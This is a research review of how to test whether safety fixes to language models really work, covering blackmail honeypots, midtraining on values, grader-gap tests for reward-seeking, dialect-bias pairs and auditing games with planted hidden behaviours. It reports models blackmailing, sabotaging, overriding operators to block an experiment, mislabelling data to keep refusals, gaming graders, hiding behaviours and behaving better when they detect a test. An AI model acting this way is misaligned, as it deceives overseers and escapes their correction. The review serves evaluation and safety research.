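Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a scaled-down version of the post-training on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off. If this training had been encouraging the behaviour, the rate should have risen. But the scaled-down version focused on alignment data, so it is weaker evidence about the rest of Claude's training.

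The researchers also changed the AI character's name in a test where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Safety training had apparently tied some of the good behaviour to the Claude character, a form of narrowing. The character in the original blackmail test was called Alex, so the name may have contributed to the high blackmail rates there too.

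In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the harmful requests in their reinforcement learning the same but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and made the system prompts more varied. Scores on the misalignment tests then improved somewhat faster. This result fits the idea of a gap in safety training, as does the earlier finding that RLHF on chat can leave misalignment in agentic tasks. The result is weaker evidence about what originally caused the blackmail, because broader safety training might help whatever the cause was.

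### Training on near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on scenarios structured like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these "honeypots", in which an AI with a strong goal finds an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation.

For another version of the training data, Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt while generating the replies, then deleted the instructions before training, as in deliberative alignment. The most effective instructions told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. Replies generated with added instructions were more likely to discuss the model's values than the earlier ones, which often just ignored the chance to misbehave.

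The table shows the average rate of misalignment on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 started at 22%, which isn't comparable with Opus 4's 96% because that figure is for blackmail alone.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, replies that resist | About 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, replies that also reason about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
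| Larger set of near-copies with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the best evidence in the study that reasons matter, because the model resisted the temptation in both sets of replies. But the replies may have differed in other ways. The added instructions asked for openness and deference as well as reflection, and in one published example the model also plans to document the problem and object through proper channels. Such examples teach a model what to do instead of misbehaving, as well as why.

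Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on good replies lowered the misalignment rate more when an instruction to stop at nothing came before the replies. This is roughly the reverse of inoculation prompting. Surprise may again explain the effect, since the reasons in the replies are the same with or without the instruction.

### Advice to users with ethical dilemmas

The most efficient dataset was quite unlike the tests. In its conversations, the AI only gives advice to a user with a dilemma, who could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the software act alone only where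 the effects are small and easy to reverse.

Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations. What the model learned from giving advice carried over to its own behaviour as an agent.

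To find out which part of the data mattered, the researchers left out steps in the process of writing it. In the full process, Claude drafted a user's request, improved it, and answered it under an instruction to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Claude then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. The misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error, without the improvement to the request, but 19% without the final rewrite, little better than with no extra training.

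The subject of the conversations therefore had little effect by itself, and most of the effect came from the content of the answers. But rewriting an answer can improve its advice, tone and explanation all at once, so a stricter test of whether reasons matter would keep each recommendation and remove only the explanation.

### Why fixing the test result is risky

Training on near-copies of the test that revealed a problem lowers the score on that test. If the problem also exists elsewhere, the developer loses the warning sign while most of the problem remains. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky for this reason. They found that training on near-copies lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misalignment on their separate automated audit. They still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak.

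Anthropic used the near-copies in training two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on near-copies. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. It does show that a model with a near-zero blackmail rate can still misbehave a good deal in other situations.

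Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. This is weak evidence of a general improvement in Haiku 4.5, but better evidence for Opus 4.5 and later models, because for them the test was a held-out evaluation, meaning that it differed in kind from anything used to train the fix.

Held-out tests can become less informative. The researchers tried many datasets and judged them partly by these tests, so they may have favoured data that happened to suit the tests. Later models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the blackmail scenario. The experiments on Sonnet 4 avoid the pretraining problem because Anthropic finished pretraining it before publishing the scenario.

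### Teaching values through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expects of AI characters. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other documents about its constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories narrate the characters' thoughts, so they can show why a character makes a decision as well as what it does. The researchers trained a base model on this text and then on a small amount of ordinary chat data.

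Training on a large dataset that emphasised the stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though neither the documents nor the stories targeted blackmail. This experiment started from a base model and measured only blackmail, so the 19% isn't comparable with the figures for Sonnet 4 above. The rate kept falling as the researchers added data, up to 350 million tokens, the most they tried.

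The same information worked less well when it was presented as questions and answers in chat. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts mainly from pretraining documents, and learn how an assistant talks from chat. Chat about the constitution could therefore teach a model that assistants make up answers on the subject.

A model might also memorise the constitution without acting on it. Among the experimental models, those that recalled it better tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly absorbed its content. But recall and behaviour may both have improved because some models saw more documents. The researchers also trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and those that were better aligned at the start remained so. That training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, so it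 didn't test whether their effect would survive training that opposed it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of text about AIs that choose well, and another on text about AIs that choose badly. Both then went through reasoning training without any safety training. Neither copy did consistently better on most chat and agentic tests, except on blackmail, where the copy trained on text about AIs that choose well did better.

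However, text about AI alignment tended to improve scores on the chat tests regardless of how the AIs in it behaved, and blackmail was one of two tests with substantial gains. OpenAI suggests that the text may have made alignment more salient to the model. Some of the drop in Anthropic's experiment could have the same cause, though Anthropic's documents discussed values directly, while OpenAI's mostly described fictional choices.

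Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used a better control for the format of the data. They trained a small set of added weights on advice and stories based on Claude's constitution, and a matching set on advice and stories based on a handbook about careful work that contained no values. They then subtracted the second set from the first to remove effects common to both. In tests on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the remaining weights almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information by an agent under threat. The content about values therefore had an effect beyond that of training on thoughtful advice and stories about AI.

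### Model Spec Midtraining

Documents about values might also change what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models on documents about a model spec, which sets out how a model should behave, and then fine-tuning them on examples. The training on documents took place in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training.

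In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical examples to prefer cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained such preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

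For the safety experiment, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They compared midtraining followed by fine-tuning with a baseline that copied the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, using conversations with written reasoning. The training conversations were single-turn, while the tests involved an email agent that discovers it may be replaced.

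| Training | Misalignment, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The baseline left out the reinforcement learning that follows in full deliberative alignment, so these figures don't show that midtraining beats the whole method. Midtraining's advantage also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. With up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment with or without midtraining, as long as the examples included reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the study covered only one kind of misalignment and did not test midtraining against reinforcement learning.

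Li and colleagues also compared a spec of five bare rules with one that explained the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules. This is direct evidence for explaining rules, although some of the benefit can come from detail alone.

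### Replications and contrary examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the models Li and colleagues released and largely confirmed the safety results. They measured misalignment of 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 after midtraining and fine-tuning. The Qwen3 baseline was again 14%, so midtraining lowered that model's misalignment only slightly.

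The cheese result was less consistent. If the documents change what a model learns from the examples, they should have a larger effect on a model that also sees the examples. Baines and colleagues measured this as

interaction = [T(documents, examples) − T(examples)] − [T(documents) − T(neither)]

where T is how strongly a model shows the value in question after the training in brackets. They tried both values on six models. The interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. In some models, the documents alone made the model more pro-American than the documents and examples together.

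A small amount of contrary data also undid much of the benefit. When the researchers replaced 2% of the fine-tuning replies with replies that violated the spec, misalignment in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%. Without midtraining, the rate with the same data was 65%, so the documents still gave considerable protection. With 20% contrary data, the midtrained model was as misaligned as the original.

In a separate experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about a charter for allocating work to ships' crews. They then trained it on examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour the lowest price over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still recalled the charter and endorsed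 it about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

### Whether Claude learned the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues switched off extended thinking, Claude's form of chain of thought, in all of these datasets, so "reasoning" in Anthropic's experiments meant the explanation a model gives the user. After training on the advice data, the model in one blackmail test listed its options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the company's decision to replace it. A model acting on ethical reasons would write this, but as with deliberative alignment, the model could have learned the explanation and the decision separately. The researchers did not test whether changing the explanations changed the decisions, or examine the model's activations.

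The models also answered differently depending on whether a question asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. The difference remained when the fine-tuning data included good answers based on the constitution, and it was still present in Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models do not fully identify with the Claude character. If so, they have partly learned the constitution as information about someone else, and their good behaviour may depend on how strongly a situation evokes Claude.

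Giving a model reasons for its rules may not help it keep to them under pressure. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on the same five rules with or without reasons, then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking them. Both versions gave in to about the same extent. Training on the rules also made the models rationalise more. By the end, they argued that the rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for a model that had only the reinforcement learning. The reasons in this experiment were odd, because they derived all the other rules from American interests, so better reasons might hold up better.

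Honeypot results are also limited as evidence of alignment. Refusing the bait is some evidence against misalignment, because a misaligned model that sometimes failed to recognise the trap would sometimes take the bait. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts taking the bait as evidence of misalignment but states that refusing it is no evidence against, which is too strong as a general rule. But a model's awareness that it is being tested can also lower the blackmail rate. When the original prompt asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, the model resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested and 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real. The gains on the wider assessment make it less likely that greater awareness explains the whole improvement, but that assessment also consists of tests, which the model may recognise.

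Anthropic designed the training and most of the tests, and it studied its own models. Some outside support comes from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team adapted methods from Anthropic and from Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on chat examples improved results on all four held-out safety tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them. Early versions could state the intended traits before they reliably acted on them, so being able to state the traits was again not enough to produce the behaviour.

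Claude models released after the fix have shown different failures in other tests. In one test from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), models had to label transcripts in which another AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the models were told that Anthropic would use this label to train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it was told that the wrong label would discourage refusals. In another scenario, Opus 4.6 acted without permission to block or alter an AI experiment it objected to in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team.

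In these cases, the models seem to have acted on ethical views in ways that Claude's constitution doesn't allow. So training a model to care about the right things may not determine how far it will go to defend them. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for such failures and chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. They did not test whether training on values had contributed to the failures.

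## How to test whether a repair reached the process

Anthropic's separate audit could expose the weakness of training on near-copies because a general repair and a narrow one would have produced different results on it. Any test of a repair must distinguish between the possible outcomes in this way. If a model would pass after any of replacement, suppression, narrowing or concealment, a pass is no evidence of which one occurred.

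Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass. To compare replacement with suppression,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | replacement) / P(pass | suppression)

If a model whose process was replaced would pass a test 90% of the time, and one whose process was only suppressed would pass 15% of the time, a pass turns even odds into six to one in favour of replacement. A test that both would always pass leaves the odds unchanged. Developers rarely know these probabilities, but before running a test they can write down what they would expect after each outcome, and drop the test if those expectations are all the same.

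### What each test can separate

Researchers have used five kinds of test that go beyond checking more answers of the same sort.

| Test | What it can separate | Baseline it needs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning test | Suppression from replacement | A model that never had the behaviour, given the same training | A block strong enough to resist that much training |
| Cue-matched prompts | Narrowing from replacement | A model without the fault, given the same prompts | Cues that nobody thought to try |
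| Held-out evaluation | Narrowing from replacement, and concealment if the scoring is also new | The unrepaired model on the same evaluation | Other situations, and good behaviour that depends on recognising a test |
| Edits to the chain of thought | Reasoning that affects the answer from reasoning that only accompanies it, which helps to detect concealment | Irrelevant edits of similar length | Causes that the model never writes down |
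| Causal intervention on activations | Suppression from replacement, if the intervention brings the old output back | A random change of the same size, and a model without the fault | Old components that the intervention didn't reach |

Most of these results mean little without a baseline model that never had the fault. In a relearning test of the hypothetical coding model, the baseline could be a copy saved before reinforcement learning. If the fault dates from pretraining, there is no clean earlier copy, so the developer has to train a comparison model without the fault or accept a weaker conclusion.

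Passing several tests is better evidence than passing one only to the extent that a model could pass some and fail others. A model that recognises evaluations might pass both the held-out evaluation and the cue-matched prompts just because it can tell it is being tested.

### Copies with opposite beliefs about the reward

A reward-seeking model, which acts on its beliefs about what earns reward, can pass even held-out evaluations as long as it guesses correctly what the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the reward-seeking work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, test for this by changing what the model believes:

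1. Choose a behaviour with two mutually exclusive forms. A Python program, for example, can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop, and the choice is a matter of style.
2. Generate about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions. Generate as many in which another party, such as the users, prefers loops.
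3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets of documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

If R is the share of programs with comprehensions, then

grader gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the users. The documents describe only what each party wants and leave out how other models behave, because a model could imitate that behaviour.

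The researchers include an opposing party to rule out the explanation that a model assumes the parties share a preference. Models did this in early trials, when the documents described one party's preference at a time. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree and used them. The researchers also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model may disbelieve them or recognise a test. When they did state them in a prompt to GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's style.

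They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew as training went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. However, the grader gap clearly grew on only two of the four main sets of tasks, and results on the other two were mixed.

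Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but couldn't complete the work without that tool. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the preferences were swapped, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

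The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents. Someone who tested only the copy with the 9% rate might have concluded that training had made the model honest. The other copy's result is evidence that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

A developer could test a safety fix by measuring the gap before and after it. If the fix changed the model's preferences, the gap should shrink. If the fix only taught the model that this grader penalises cheating, new documents to the contrary should bring the cheating back. Højmark and colleagues did not make this comparison, so nobody yet knows how well it would work.

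A small gap would also be hard to interpret. The absence of a gap could mean that the model doesn't follow the grader or that the documents failed to implant the beliefs. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked, and models that could state the new facts when asked often failed to use them in complicated tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers did not check broadly for such changes. More capable models may notice that the beliefs are implanted. In the comments on a blog version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers thought developers could probably already train current models to become highly aware of false facts.

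### Pairs that differ in one disguised feature

Changing the input takes much less compute than fine-tuning copies of the model. The hint experiment already changes the input, comparing two versions of a prompt that differ in one feature. If safety training taught the model to be careful whenever a prompt names a sensitive subject, the feature has to imply the subject without naming it.

In the best-known example, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the models were to give adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. These prompts never mentioned race. For comparison, the researchers also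 asked the models explicitly about African Americans.

They then compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contains | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only a difference in dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

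The improvement with explicit mentions was large, but the change with dialect was not statistically significant. A test that named the group would have suggested that training had removed the prejudice, when it remained in responses to prompts that didn't name the group. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

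The experiment used only nine prompts per condition, so it could have missed a small improvement. GPT-3.5 was also a later model that differed from GPT-3 in more than the addition of human feedback. But a general difference between the models wouldn't easily explain why one measure improved so much and the other hardly at all.

Newer studies find that models still respond to dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets, each with a dialect and a standard version, for 12 traits. The models rated the standard versions more favourably, and the gap generally grew when they saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Labelling the dialects widened the gap further in two of the models when they compared the tweets directly. Kondapally and colleagues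 also describe *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), which found similar associations in German.

However, these models rated the tweets rather than the people who wrote them. The largest effects included those on ratings of "articulation" and "unsophistication", which may partly reflect how formal a tweet is. Labelling a dialect also differs from naming a racial group, so the result for labelled tweets doesn't directly contradict Hofmann and colleagues.

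Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, included a control that any paired test needs. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured the probability of adjectives that might describe a tenant, neighbour or room-mate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after African American English than after standard English, and about 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin. When they replaced the dialects with a trivial difference, such as whether the person likes red or blue, the probabilities shifted almost as much.

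Some of the measured effect is just these models' sensitivity to any change in wording. For Nigerian Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely for a room-mate, which no coherent stereotype would predict. The direction of the effect is better evidence than its size. For African American English, negative adjectives became more likely in all ten models in the room-mate test and in nine in the neighbour test.

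Pairs can also reveal influences that a model's written reasoning leaves out. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search in seven models that decided on job interviews, loans and university places. One language model suggests attributes that might matter and writes versions of each application with and without them. The method then counts the pairs in which the decision changes. If b changes favour the attribute and c go against it, the standard McNemar statistic is

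(b − c)² / (b + c)

An attribute with no effect should produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. With 180 changes one way and 120 the other, the test statistic is 12, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about once in 2,000 tests. The method sets a stricter threshold when it tests many attributes, and discards any attribute that the model often cites as a reason.

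In one case, a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

All the unmentioned gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. A test that looked only for the historical bias against these groups would have missed them. Arcuschin and colleagues did not compare the models with versions from before safety training, so we can't tell from the study whether attempts to remove the old bias produced the new one. They also warn that a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended attribute, although they filtered out 42% of the candidate attributes for such reasons.

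A developer should also put the pairs into the kind of prompt that customers use, because *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports a large gap between how well bias fixes work in common evaluations and in realistic ones.

For the coding model, one version of a task could include the unit tests and the other could leave them out. A model that works from the description should write programs that do equally well on hidden tests in both cases. The trivial comparison would use two versions that differ only in the name of a variable.

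### What 800 clean samples establish

Suppose a developer samples 800 replies from a repaired model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the samples are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)⁸⁰⁰

which is 5% when p is about 3/800, or 0.4%. With 95% confidence, the developer can therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.4%. The same shortcut, 3 divided by the number of samples, works for any large sample without a failure.

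The bound holds only for the distribution that the samples came from. For example, Betley and colleagues' main test of emergent misalignment has eight questions, and asking each of them 100 times gives 800 answers. If there are no failures, the bound limits the average failure rate on those eight questions. But the test still includes only eight of the questions that users might ask. If each possible question either triggers the fault or doesn't, eight questions without a failure only rule out the possibility that more than about 31% of questions trigger it.

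The choice of prompts strongly affects whether a test detects misalignment, as the model that Dubiński and colleagues retrained on good chat examples shows. If its true rates of misaligned answers are one in 2,400 on ordinary questions and 0.41% under the code format, a test with 800 ordinary samples would find no misaligned answers 72% of the time, compared with 4% for 800 samples in the code format.

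A random sample will probably miss a rare trigger unless the sample is very large. Suppose the model always fails when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A random sample of 800 conversations has a 99.2% chance of missing it. The developer would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including it. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures daily. No number of samples will reveal the fault if the test prompts come from a source where the phrase never occurs. But a developer who suspects the phrase could expose the fault with a single prompt that contains it.

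Measuring probabilities can extract more information from a small test than counting failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that a given query leads to a harmful output, which can be small but above zero even if the model refuses every time the tester tries it. They convert p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and find that the highest score among n queries rises roughly in a straight line with log n. Fitting the line to the ten highest scores in a small test gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries. Forecasts of misuse risk from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

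A developer could compare the probability p of the old bad output before and after a fix to see how much the fix lowered it, even if neither test produced a failure. The forecasts assume later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they can't account for a trigger that the test queries lack.

### Checking the tests on planted faults

When a test finds nothing, the model may have no fault or the test may not work. To tell these apart, researchers train a known fault into a model and check whether the test finds it.

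Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, contrastive beliefs identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the test, because the original model already favoured the grader and training it to please users had worked least well. That is plausible, but they explained the miss after seeing it, so the test's error rate remains uncertain.

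Two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tasks provided a more independent check. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had also judged that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more.

Arcuschin and colleagues used a system prompt to give a model 40 biases to hide and 40 to state openly. Their method found 34 of the hidden biases and correctly set aside all the open ones. But every model in this test had a bias, so the test doesn't measure how often the method would report a bias in a model that has none.

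In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic has replicated a model from one such game by training Llama 3.3 70B on material that included documents about 52 biases in reward models. Prompting alone has not exposed the replica's hidden aim. These games are realistic but too small to measure error rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), about models that deliberately underperform, used ten models and one team of investigators. The investigators already knew the answers when they tried several of the methods that looked promising.

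*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents about the model, and then trained the models in two ways not to confess it. An AI investigator examined each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

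| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Having the model continue many texts revealed more than 80% of the behaviours planted through documents, but helped much less with those planted through conversations. Tools that read or change activations helped somewhat with the easiest models, but often made the investigator less successful with harder ones.

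If the best method finds 58% of faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean audit lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to about 30%. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the small amount of training they used to plant preferences created surface patterns more than deep preferences.

A test of repairs also needs to be checked on repairs made for that purpose. A developer could plant a fault in a model, suppress it in one copy with a simple output block, and compare that copy with a model that never had the fault. A useful test should clearly distinguish the two. The results would also give rough estimates of the probabilities in Bayes' rule, at least for that kind of fault.

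### Why a test loses value as a training target

Sheshadri and colleagues' models also show that training against a test can make it unreliable. Many of the models originally admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, so asking was a good test. Training against confessions made confessions much rarer, but all the models still showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, so a denial was now poor evidence that the behaviour was absent.

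The damage can be less obvious when the training target looks like the goal itself. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the same ratings it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, as in training, the differences shrank for half the traits. When it compared the two versions side by side, they shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Equal ratings on the training pairs would have been a poor guide to how the model compares two applicants.

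A developer can also weaken a test without training on it, by using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 candidate fixes all leave the fault in place, and the test misses it 15% of the time, independently for each candidate. The chance that at least one candidate passes is

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

A developer who tries all 20 fixes and keeps whichever passes will almost certainly end up with a faulty model that scores well. To avoid this, the developer can choose the fix with one set of tests and judge it with a separate set. The two sets should contain different kinds of tests, because a random split of the same prompts would leave both sets with the same blind spots.

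### An order of work after a fix

It makes sense for the company with the coding model to start with the tests that need no further training, and to run the others only once the model has passed those. The company has to do some of the preparation before it applies the fix.

1. Save a copy of the model as it is, and if possible one from before the fault appeared. Keep the data that caused the fault. Set aside some tests that nobody working on the fix will see, and write down which results would count against replacement.
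2. After the fix, run the original tests and report the number of samples and the source of the prompts along with the failure rate. A failure here ends the process early.
3. Look for concealment by scoring the outcome in a new way. For the coding model, this means running hidden tests with new inputs and having programmers read some of the code. If no part of the training graded the chain of thought, compare it with what the programs do.
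4. Look for narrowing with longer tasks, tool use and prompts that resemble the data behind the fault. Add paired inputs, including trivial pairs, and run everything on the saved copies too.
5. Look for suppression by retraining the repaired model and the clean copy on the same unrelated code, and comparing how often each looks up answers afterwards. Causal interventions can help to locate what remains. This step matters most if the company plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.
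6. If the model reasons about graders, or has been through a lot of reinforcement learning, measure the grader gap in the repaired model and the saved copy. Treat a small gap as inconclusive unless both have clearly absorbed the documents.
7. Run the tests set aside at the start, once. If the model fails, those tests become part of the development work, and the next version needs new ones.
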